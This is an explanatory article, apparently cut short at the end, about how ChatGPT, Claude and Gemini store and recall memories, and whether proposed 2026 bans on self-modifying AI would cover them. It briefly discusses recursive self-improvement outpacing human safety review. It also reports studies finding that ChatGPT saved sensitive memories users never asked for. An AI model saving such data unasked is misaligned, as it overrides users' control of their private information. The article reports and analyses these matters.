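# Chatbot memory features and bans on self-modifying AI

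## What chatbot memory is and what a self-modification ban forbids

Chatbot memory lets AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. In the autumn of 2026, several American politicians proposed bans on AI systems that improve or modify themselves. They were worried about AI that builds better AI, which is very different from a chatbot that stores information about its users. But a loosely worded ban could also cover memory, because the information an assistant stores changes as people use it.

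Suppose a user mentions in March, while asking about something else, that she is vegetarian. In June she opens a new conversation and asks for a week of quick dinners. Every recipe she gets is vegetarian, although she never asked for that. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a test much like this, in which a vegetarian user asks for meal suggestions and OpenAI checks whether they fit.

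The company's servers saved her March remark as a note, something like "the user is vegetarian", without changing the model. In June, the software gave the model that note along with her question.

### The model and the text around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on the model weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then copies the finished weights to its servers. The model uses these weights to answer questions, but answering does not change them.

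The model's other input is the context, which is all the text it receives when it answers. The context includes the user's latest message, the earlier messages of the current conversation and any recalled memories. It also includes system instructions, which come before the latest message. The company writes these instructions, and the user normally never sees them. They specify what tone to take, what to refuse and which tools are available, such as web search.

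In symbols, with W for the weights and C for the context, and leaving aside some deliberate randomness in the choice of words:

answer = f(W, C)

Without memory, C in June consists of the system instructions and the request for dinners. Memory adds a line about the user being vegetarian. W is the same either way, so the difference between the two answers comes entirely from C.

That difference can be large. OpenAI has published pairs of answers to the same question, one with memory and one without. In one pair, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist. With memory, it recommends a specific trigger that fits the camera housing and one of the flashes the user already owns. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, so they show how much a few lines of context can change an answer, but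 not how often memory helps.

OpenAI's announcement describes memory as context for future chats and does not mention weights. It also describes a summary page where users can read, correct or dismiss what the system has stored. Such a page would be very hard to offer if the information were stored in the weights, because no single weight represents a fact such as one person's diet.

The company may well have replaced the model between March and June. The assistant's weights would then be different, but they would have changed for every user at once, because the company decided to release a new model. The note about her diet would carry over because it is stored outside the model.

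ChatGPT as a whole is an assistant, meaning the product a person opens and types into. It consists of a model, system instructions, tools, the software that connects them, and a memory store, which is the saved text about a user that the company keeps outside the weights for use in later conversations. People often call both the model and the assistant "the AI", and Anthropic uses the name Claude for both. The distinction matters here because what she said in March changed the assistant but not the model.

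### What memory is easy to confuse with

A memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. An assistant doesn't need it within a single conversation. If a user says she is vegetarian and asks for recipes two messages later, her remark is still in the context, and the model processes it again. A new conversation starts without those messages.

Custom instructions, the standing directions that a user types into a settings box, also carry over between conversations. Examples are "I am vegetarian" and "keep answers short". OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) assigns them to what a user wants to state outright, and memory to what comes up in conversation. The two may differ little for the model, since both supply information alongside the question. But the user writes custom instructions, and nobody would describe a person filling in a settings box as a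 machine modifying itself. The system writes memories, sometimes because the user asks it to, as in "remember that I'm vegetarian". ChatGPT also has a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that automatically goes over past chats and updates the stored memories without a request.

People often confuse memory with training on users' chats. Unlike memory, training on the conversations a company collects changes the model's weights, and it changes them for everyone who uses the resulting model. OpenAI puts the memory switch in the personalization menu and the training switch in the data controls. A user can therefore keep memory on and training off, in which case the note about her diet affects only her own conversations. She can also do the reverse, and then the assistant remembers nothing from one chat to the next, but her chats may still be used to train a later model. Companies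 on ChatGPT's business plans have memory, although OpenAI says it does not train on their content. A temporary chat avoids both memory and training.

The two settings are separate, but OpenAI's statement on training covers the content that users provide, "including memories". If she leaves training on, the contents of her memory store could become training material. Even then, the weights would change because the company ran a training process, at a time of its choosing, on data from a great many people, not because the assistant retrained itself in response to her preferences.

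### Why people want to ban self-modifying AI

Self-modification means that a system changes some part of itself. It becomes self-improvement when the change makes the system more capable. The politicians are mostly concerned with a further step, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each improved system produces the next. The office of California's governor defines RSI as a scenario where a model "can design its own successor without human input", in a release that appears in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

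AI companies already use their models to write code and carry out research for the next models. If a better model speeds up that work, its successor arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Suppose, as an illustration, that one generation takes twelve months to build and each new generation takes half as long as the one before. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and their total stays under two years however many generations follow. If a proper safety review takes four months, reviewers can finish within each of the first two intervals. In the third, the next model is ready before they have finished reviewing the last one, and the backlog grows with each generation after that.

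The halving is doubtful because research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that can't be rushed. AI could make researchers much faster without cutting the interval by close to half. There is some evidence of acceleration, though. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bans, reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A doubling on well-specified tasks is far from a runaway loop, but the early part of one would look like this.

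Supporters of strong limits expect much more. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027, and that progress could then run at 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times its present speed. These are an advocate's forecasts, and the wide range reflects how little anyone knows. The argument for a ban requires only that capability grow faster than people can check it, even if progress never reaches the top of that range. Checking may be getting harder anyway. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of AI developers, says that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful.

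Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a "speed limit" on RSI. It could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the illustration above, a 90-day wait would keep the interval at three months or more. Whether that is enough depends on how long a good review takes, and Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Others want an outright ban. In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

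A saved line about someone's diet is surely harmless on its own, and it does not help anybody build a stronger model. Whether a ban would allow it depends on the ban's wording.

### Which part counts as "itself"

Short descriptions of these proposals tend to rely on a reflexive pronoun. For example, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning would ban "AI models that improve themselves" until federal safeguards exist. It is unclear which object "themselves" refers to.

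If "itself" means the weights, or the program code that runs them, then memory is not self-modification. Saving a memory adds a line to a file of notes and leaves the weights and code unchanged. Other users notice no difference, and the assistant loses the information if the note is deleted. Another argument for this reading is that a ban that counted any change of context as self-modification would prohibit chatbots altogether, because every message changes the context and therefore what the model produces next.

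If "itself" means the assistant, memory may well be self-modification. The memory store is part of the assistant, the assistant writes to it, and its later behavior differs as a result. The argument from absurdity has less force here, because an ordinary message drops out when the conversation ends, while a memory stays and affects conversations months later. The fact that the store is only text doesn't settle much, because system instructions are only text too, and most people would think an assistant that rewrote its own system instructions was modifying itself. On this reading, the companies' own language does not help them much. OpenAI told its customers in an April 2025 update, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." That is marketing, and a court might give it little weight, but it describes a product that gets better through use.

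Neither reading fits the feared loop well, because a model can design a successor with different weights while remaining unchanged itself. Read literally, a ban on a system modifying "itself" could therefore cover an assistant that saves a dietary preference but not a model that builds its own replacement. Drafters can fix this by naming successors or AI research explicitly. They can also define "self" to include a whole line of products, but the broader the definition, the more ordinary software the ban covers.

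### Whether any such ban is in force

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal ban on self-modifying or self-improving AI. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress, but that there was no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. The broadest of them is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in September. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Khanna had announced his bill but not introduced it when Stan wrote about it at the end of September. The heads of the large AI companies also signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary.

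California's government went further in November, recommending that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. According to Wiblin, this means limiting the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI doing AI research. The cap would fall short of a ban, and the recommendations have no binding force without the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Wiblin says a law that California passes in 2027 would by default not take effect until January 2028.

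The evidence is weaker for the other states and for other countries. There appears to be no credible news report of an enacted ban on self-improving AI anywhere, but an absence of news reports is weaker evidence than a reading of each jurisdiction's statutes. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders and Casar proposal has so far placed no new restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

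## How assistants save, store and recall information about a user

A memory feature has to save something a user mentions and then find it again when a later question calls for it. Two formulas describe the cycle:

answer = f(W, P, R(M, q), q)

M' = U(W, M, c)

In the first formula, W is the model weights, P is the instructions, M is the memory store, and q is the user's question along with any earlier messages in the same conversation. R is retrieval, which selects the text in the store that seems relevant to the question. Together, P, R(M, q) and q make up the context, which was C in the earlier formula. In the second formula, c is a conversation, U is the update, and M' is the store after the update. The second formula includes W because the model usually writes the text that goes into the store.

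In the vegetarian user's case, c was the March conversation, M' was her old memory store plus one new line, and R retrieved that line in June. The model's weights, W, stayed the same throughout.

Because each update starts from the previous store, the memories build up. After the nth conversation, the store is

Mₙ = U(W, Mₙ₋₁, cₙ)

and cₙ contains answers that the older memories had already influenced. Mistakes could therefore reinforce themselves. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper about Gemini, gives the example of a coffee-shop enthusiast who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary focused on coffee shops. If an update then treated that itinerary as further evidence of what the user likes, the next trip would be worse. Google does not report that this happens, and an update that gave more weight to the user's words than to the model's would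 make it less likely.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Sometimes the user asks the assistant to remember something. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example "Remember that I don't own a car." An assistant can also save details without being asked, either during the conversation or through an automatic process that goes through old chats later.

Users can also write memories themselves, for example by typing "Always give me vegetarian recipes" in Gemini's settings and saving it. If a user instead asks the model during a chat to remember something, the model often has to word the memory itself, because a remark such as "I can't eat that either" makes no sense without the surrounding messages. The model does much more in background synthesis, the kind of process that OpenAI calls dreaming, where it has to judge which facts matter, combine facts from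 different chats and drop expired ones.

A language model only produces text, so other software has to save the information, usually through a tool call. The model outputs a short structured request, for example to add a line to a file, and the assistant's software carries it out. Searches work in much the same way, except that the software adds the results to the context before the model continues.

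The stored text may be a list of separate facts, a running summary or a set of short files. Some assistants also search the old conversations directly. In that case, the chat history is the store, and updating it only means keeping the transcript.

### How a memory reaches the model

The simplest form of retrieval is to give the model the whole store every time. Two hundred notes of twenty words each come to 4,000 words, which a current model can easily take in along with a question. But this stops working once the store includes years of conversations or a mailbox. Venkatachary says that Gemini 3's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select what to give the model.

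One common method is dense retrieval, which Gemini's system builds on. A program converts each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then does the same with the question. If the program scales all the vectors to length one, it can measure how similar a question q and a passage d are by multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding up the results:

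s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₖdₖ

Suppose the request for dinners becomes (0.8, 0.6), the note about the user's diet becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a note about her tax return becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The diet note scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the tax note scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the software includes the diet note and leaves out the tax note. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Because vectors reflect meaning, a search for "quick dinners" can find the note "the user is vegetarian" even though they share no words.

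Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may not retrieve everything relevant, so someone who asks for a summary of last month's activities might get only a fraction of them. The user can't easily tell, because an incomplete answer reads much like a complete one.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. Recalled text can also affect steps before the answer. For example, if the user asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT may add her location or diet to its web search query.

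### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 with saved memories, which are individual items in a searchable list. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, in response to strong cues. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July."

Suppose she says this in May. The word "remember" prompts ChatGPT to add an item about the trip to its list. When she asks in June what to pack, ChatGPT can take Singapore's heat into account. In August the item still describes the trip as upcoming, because the 2024 system doesn't go back to revise it. If she had mentioned Singapore only in passing, ChatGPT might not have saved anything about it.

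Entries in a list of this kind can also conflict. The technology news site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both were true when the user said them, but a model that receives only the first may recommend a long run to someone with a sprained ankle.

In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a process that drew on the chat history as well as the list of saved memories, so it could pick up facts that came up naturally in conversation. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said that she likes Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The page advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. OpenAI now acknowledges that the first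 version of dreaming was never good enough to work without the list.

OpenAI began offering the present system to paying Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States on June 4, 2026. The system is built on dreaming and continually updates a broad summary of what seems relevant about the user. Some users can still go back to the older list.

Under this system, the user planning the trip to Singapore no longer has to say "remember". ChatGPT has already stored, from her earlier travel planning, that she enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. When she asks for help with her free days after a work trip, it suggests a day at the Mandai wildlife parks that ends with the Night Safari, and it reminds her to check the hotel's air conditioning. In OpenAI's example without memory, the plan starts with the Marina Bay waterfront and dinner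 at a hawker center, a busy food hall. The version with memory ranks hawker centers last because she dislikes cramped seating.

Before the trip, the store has an entry like "You're going to Singapore in July". After it, dreaming changes the entry to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user does not have to report that she is home, because the process can work out from the date that the trip is over. The date is therefore another input to the update U, and M can change even without a new conversation. The store also keeps the fact that she went to Singapore, which may be useful the next time she plans a holiday.

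OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for takeout that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT works out that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and lists 24-hour places there. With an updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California. The model reasons correctly about the time in Singapore, so the error in the first answer lies entirely in M, which wrongly places the user there.

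Background synthesis takes more computing power than keeping a list because the company has to run a model over people's old chats even when they aren't asking anything. This helps explain why free users had to wait. OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth before the rollout became practical.

ChatGPT can now draw on sources that include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users see a summary page, which The Decoder describes as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI calls this page a high-level view that may omit details, including details from sources that the page does not show individually. OpenAI's announcement and help page do not give a schedule for dreaming or identify the model that carries it out.

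### Claude

Anthropic added chat search to Claude in August 2025. It is available on paid plans, and the user normally triggers it by asking something like "What did we discuss about the budget?" According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the searches use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model writes its answer. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the answer links to the chats it used.

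Chat search needs no saved memories, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter later. A user can find the name of a paint color that she mentioned once, eight months ago, and that any sensible summary would have left out. But she has to realize that an old conversation is relevant. Someone who asks for dinner ideas, for example, is unlikely to also ask the assistant to check past chats for mentions of their diet.

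Anthropic's first automatic memory dealt with that problem by having Claude condense a user's chats into a summary. Claude rebuilt the summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project (a separate workspace for related chats, with its own memory). In terms of the first formula, R returned the whole summary whatever the question was.

Claude's memory updated once a day, so if a user mentioned in the morning that a deadline had moved and opened a new chat that afternoon, Claude could still be working from the old date. If the user told Claude directly to change its memory, the correction applied to the next conversation.

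In 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with topic files. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that Claude writes during the chat, instead of summarizing conversations after they end. If a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, Claude has the new date in her next conversation, even if she never asked it to remember. By December 2026 only a small number of business customers still had the old summary, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*.

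OpenAI's ChatGPT first wrote notes during a chat and now relies on a process that runs afterwards, while Anthropic's Claude made the opposite change. Writing during the chat makes a new fact available at once, but a background process can compare conversations held months apart and detect that a date has passed. Anthropic does not describe any process that would revise the September deadline in October if the user never mentioned it again.

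Anthropic has also not explained on its help page how Claude chooses among the topic files when a conversation begins. Claude may load all of them, since they are short, or search them.

The same change connected Claude's memory to Cowork, Anthropic's agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as putting together a document, instead of only replying to messages. If a user plans a conference with Claude in chat and then asks Cowork to build the budget, Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. Information from a Cowork task can also appear in later chats. Cowork uses memory only when it runs in the cloud, on remote servers, and not when it runs on the user's own computer.

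This broadens both formulas. The input c can now be a task as well as a conversation, and the memory store affects the agent's work as well as the answers the user reads. A user can easily spot and ignore a wrong headcount in a chat reply, but the same error in a budget may spread through every line.

### Gemini

Google introduced Gemini's first memory feature, saved info, in late 2024. It worked much like ChatGPT's list. Users added items by typing them into the settings or asking Gemini to save them during a chat.

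In February 2025, Google began letting paying subscribers have Gemini use information from relevant past chats to answer a question, or summarize an earlier discussion (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). Subscribers had to ask Gemini to look back until six months later, when Google added a setting that let it learn from past conversations over time (9to5Google, 2025, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’*).

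Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who has discussed a favorite comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme that is "unique to me". Gemini might suggest a party based on her favorite character, with themed food and a photo booth. Her request doesn't mention comics, so searching her old chats for the words she typed would be unlikely to find that interest. The system must either have recorded it already or infer it from those chats when she asks.

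The largest expansion came in January 2026, when Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube, Search and other Google services that the user connects. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes using it at a tire shop. Gemini suggested all-weather tires after finding family road trips in his photos, read his license plate number from a picture and used Gmail to identify the version of his minivan. He had never told Gemini any of this. In effect, M had grown to include years of data he had stored with Google for other reasons.

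Venkatachary illustrates the steps with a request for restaurants near a hotel on an upcoming trip. The model infers that it needs the hotel's location and searches recent emails for the booking. It also looks for past restaurant reservations, which indicate what the user likes. In the next step, which Google calls "context packing", the system selects and combines the useful pieces, then places them in what the paper calls the model's working memory, which corresponds to the context. The model then writes its recommendations.

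Information that nobody saved on purpose, such as an emailed receipt, is easier to misread than what a user says about herself in a chat, such as "I'm vegetarian." Someone who buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday may start getting suggestions for heavy metal concerts because the receipt is the only evidence in his mailbox. Venkatachary also mentions a user who bought the first book in a series and returned it the next day. Gemini could still recommend the second book, since it may treat a record of a purchase as proof that the user kept the first.

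Google has renamed these features several times, so older descriptions are confusing. In 2025, "Personal context" covered saved info and past chats. Personal Intelligence has since replaced it as the general brand, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, March 2026) announced that "past chats" would be renamed "memory".

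Access has widened over the same period. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that recall of past chats was reaching free users everywhere except Europe, and free access to Personal Intelligence began in March, according to Android Authority. By June, the assistant's voice version could also use past chats and some connected apps (9to5Google, *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, 2026).

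As of November 2026, Gemini draws on a user's past chats, standing instructions and connected Google apps. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Gemini builds a profile from past chats and can consult it when answering. A new page shows the main points as a bulleted list that the user can edit, and Google keeps a history of the edits.

Gemini probably also stores material that it has worked out in advance, although Google's descriptions emphasize searching data in real time. In March 2026 Google warned on a help page that if a user deletes or changes an email or photo, Gemini may not reflect this until days later. If Gemini looked up the original every time, it would reflect the change at once. The delay suggests that it uses an index or some stored conclusions, although Google does not explain the delay.

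As with ChatGPT, some of what Gemini recalls can be used for training. Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used to produce its answers, but says it does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward adds that Google takes steps to filter or obscure personal data before training.

### Other assistants, and a comparison

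Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat all gained memory features in 2025. At launch, each saved details from a user's conversations and used them in later ones, so the two formulas also apply to these products. Meta AI could also use information from a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, much as Gemini now uses Gmail. Current versions may differ.

The table compares the main features of the three assistants described above.

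| Product and feature | How it writes | What it stores | How it recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (2024) | During the chat, mostly on request | List of single items | Adds items to later chats |
| ChatGPT, dreaming (2025, rebuilt in 2026) | Background process reads past chats | Synthesized memories, with a summary for the user | Looks for context when it is likely to help |
| Claude, chat search (2025) | No separate write | Past conversations | Searches when the user asks |
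| Claude, older summary | Automatic rebuild every 24 hours | One summary, plus one per project | Supplies the summary to every new chat outside projects |
| Claude, topic files (2026) | During the chat, with or without a request | Short files by topic | Not described in detail |
| Gemini, saved info (2024) | User types it or asks in a chat | List of facts and preferences | Adds them to later chats |
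| Gemini, memory (2025) | Automatic, from past chats | Past chats and, according to Engadget, a profile | Automatic when relevant |
| Gemini, connected apps (2026) | No separate write by the user | Emails, photos and activity in Google services | Searches, then context packing |

Most of the table's information comes from the companies, and outsiders can check only part of it. For example, they can test who has a feature. Google limited the new summary page to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the country, in a web browser but not in the mobile app. Testers can also mention a fact in one chat and see whether it affects another. If it does, the assistant carried the fact over, but testers can't tell from this whether it used a saved note,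 a summary or a search of old chats.

The labels that assistants attach to their answers only partly show what stored information they used. OpenAI cautions that the list of sources under a response may not include everything that shaped it. Google says that Gemini may occasionally display its "Your saved info" label by mistake. Users can also ask the assistant what it has stored, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write out its memories word for word. The model can do this because it receives the memories as text, but it can't list memories that weren't retrieved, and language models sometimes make errors even when copying.

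### Moving memories to another assistant

Users can now transfer their saved memories when they switch assistants. Anthropic provides a prompt that the user pastes into her old assistant, which asks it to list every memory it has stored about her, in her own words where possible. She then copies the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as individual entries. Google introduced a similar tool in March 2026, and The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* describes it as borrowed from Anthropic.

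Such a transfer doesn't move any weights. The user goes from f(W₁, P₁, R₁(M, q), q) to f(W₂, P₂, R₂(M, q), q), where W₁ is the old model, W₂ is the new one, and M stays roughly the same. A saved note that the user is vegetarian works with both models because both can read it. This is probably the clearest evidence that these memories are separate from any particular model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models separately, so a preference stored only in one model's weights could not be copied and pasted into another.

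M is only roughly the same because two models process the text during the import. The old assistant selects what to list and may summarize or omit details, so Anthropic instructs it in the prompt not to do either, then asks whether the list is complete. The new assistant selects what to keep. Anthropic warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work and describes the import feature as experimental.

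Google also accepts complete chat histories. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, a user can download her conversations from ChatGPT or Claude and upload up to five compressed files a day to Gemini, each up to 5 gigabytes. She can then search and continue them there. Gemini gets the original messages, including remarks that neither assistant saved as a memory, so it doesn't have to rely on the old assistant's summary.

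## What the memory stores hold and what users can control

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the contents of their memory stores only in broad terms. OpenAI says ChatGPT can remember "relevant preferences and details" from a user's chats and other sources. Anthropic lists more for Claude: the user's role and projects, the people and places in her work and life, how she likes to communicate, and technical preferences such as coding style. The people and places are new, as Anthropic's description of the older summary covered only work. For Gemini, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) mentions facts, interests and preferences, along with "personalised insights" that Gemini generates.

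A user can't tell from these lists how much of a typical store is trivial, how much is private, or how much people asked the chatbot to save. Researchers have partly answered those questions for ChatGPT by studying memories that users donated.

### What researchers found in donated memories

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data this way and donated it. Most lived in Europe or the United States. All had at least 100 conversations, so they probably used ChatGPT more than the average person. ChatGPT had stored memories for 65 of them, 2,050 in total, or about 32 per person.

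ChatGPT's records link each memory to the message that led to it, so the researchers could check whether the user had asked for it. They searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request behind only 84 of the memories, or 4%, and found requests from only 25 people.

A keyword search can miss requests. Someone who types "from now on, use metric units" clearly wants ChatGPT to keep using them, but may use none of the words on the list. Still, the true share would not reach even a quarter unless the search had missed more than 400 requests.

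Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result with a larger and very different group. They examined 7,051 memories from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their data in February 2026. Using a keyword search that covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, they found that 4.64% of the memories came from a user's request. The two studies share the weakness of keyword searches, but this weakness is unlikely to explain most of the result in both.

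The donated data suggest that ChatGPT did not need strong cues to save a memory, although OpenAI says saved memories relied on them. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, for instance, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." OpenAI did disclose in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". Zaman and Hoque think this conflicts with another line in the same documentation, which told users that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers. Both statements can be true, since users who can delete a memory have some control over it, but only after ChatGPT has saved it and only if they notice.

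Dash and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the memories by content. It labeled 28% as personal data under the GDPR and 7% as belonging to the law's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. But 91% of participants had personal data in their memories, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had health information.

These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labeled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average. The 28% also looks low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably includes even a note about Nirvana once it is attached to someone's account.

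The researchers also classified 52% of the memories as psychological, meaning they described the user's emotions, beliefs, intentions or desires. One example was a fear of failure in major career decisions. But most of these memories fell under "desires", which include ordinary preferences, so "the user prefers short answers" could count as psychological.

Most memories were accurate. GPT-4o judged that the user had stated 77% of them, either directly or in different words, and that another 14% followed logically from what the user had said. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some of these ratings were probably too low, because a few memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have.

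Zaman and Hoque, who looked mainly at health, report that 41% of memories disclosed health information. Nearly two-thirds of these, however, were in a category for a person's age, gender or occupation. The model that labeled the memories also gave 82% of all the memories the lowest risk score, which the researchers define as no personal health data. That leaves only 18% that could contain such data, so the two figures can't both be right, and the lower one seems safer to use.

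Only about 3.6% of the memories had one of the two highest risk scores, which cover details such as a named clinic, a patient number or a stigmatized condition. About the same share of conversations had those scores, so the figures don't support the researchers' claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details.

Saving a remark can still change what it means. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, a passing question about physical discomfort became a note that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough". A cough may last a week, but the older list kept such a note until the user deleted it. Dreaming should handle such notes better because it revises memories over time.

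Neither study covers the system OpenAI launched in June 2026. The studies may also be hard to repeat, since Zaman and Hoque believe ChatGPT's data export no longer contains memory entries. Anthropic says its exports do include Claude's memories, which would make a similar study of Claude possible.

### Rules for sensitive subjects

At the time of Dash and colleagues' study, OpenAI's documentation said that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, on its own initiative. This training seems to have worked only partly. Seven percent of the 2,050 memories, or about 143, were in the special categories, but the researchers found only 84 requests to save a memory of any kind. Even if every request had concerned a sensitive subject, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories unasked. The labels are too uncertain for an exact count, but the gap is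 fairly large.

OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. For people who don't want this, it recommends using a temporary chat without personalization.

Claude has the strictest rules of the three. By default, it does not save information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or similar subjects. The first time this rule keeps it from saving something, it shows a notice where the user can turn on a setting that allows sensitive memories. With the setting on, Claude can remember a gluten allergy when it plans meals, to use Anthropic's example.

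The setting applies only to later conversations, so Claude does not go back and save information it declined to save earlier. Each time it saves something sensitive, it shows another notice. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this notice, and Claude does not save sensitive information there. If the user turns the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive memories it has saved.

Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to, and it tells the user when it refuses such a request.

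The rules depend on Claude recognizing a sensitive subject, which is not always easy. For example, "The user is vegetarian" looks like an ordinary preference, but adding "because she is a Jain" reveals her religion. The researchers who labeled ChatGPT memories by hand disagreed in about one in eight cases, so Claude probably misjudges some as well. There appears to be no independent test of how often it does.

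The rules also cover only what Claude writes to memory. If a user discusses an illness, the conversation stays in their chat history, where chat search may find it, unless they delete it or use an incognito chat (Claude's version of a temporary chat).

Google takes nearly the opposite approach. When Gemini's memory is on, Google says it "may use sensitive info" from users' chats to personalize answers, and it suggests temporary chats for anything they don't want Gemini to remember. Users can also save their own instructions, and Google blocks only those that may violate its terms of service.

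Gemini has one extra restriction for connected apps such as Gmail. Woodward says Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, although it will discuss such data if the user asks. This limits what Gemini infers or brings up, but not what it can read. For example, it can still use an email from a cancer clinic to answer a question about next week's appointments.

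### Which features are on by default

Claude's memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts. On Team and Enterprise plans it is off by default, and an owner has to make it available before employees can use it. Chat search is on by default wherever Anthropic offers it.

Google separates Gemini's memory of past chats from its access to other apps. Memory is on by default, as Google explained in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* when it extended the feature to all Canadian users. Access to other apps is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect, according to a Google statement quoted by Android Central. Google names consent as its legal basis for memory where EU or UK data protection law applies.

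OpenAI's help page explains how to turn ChatGPT's memory off but doesn't give a general default setting for personal accounts. Most users seem to have it on. Of the 1,057 users in Zaman and Hoque's sample, 766 had at least one saved memory, although very few of those memories were saved at the user's request.

### Viewing and correcting memories

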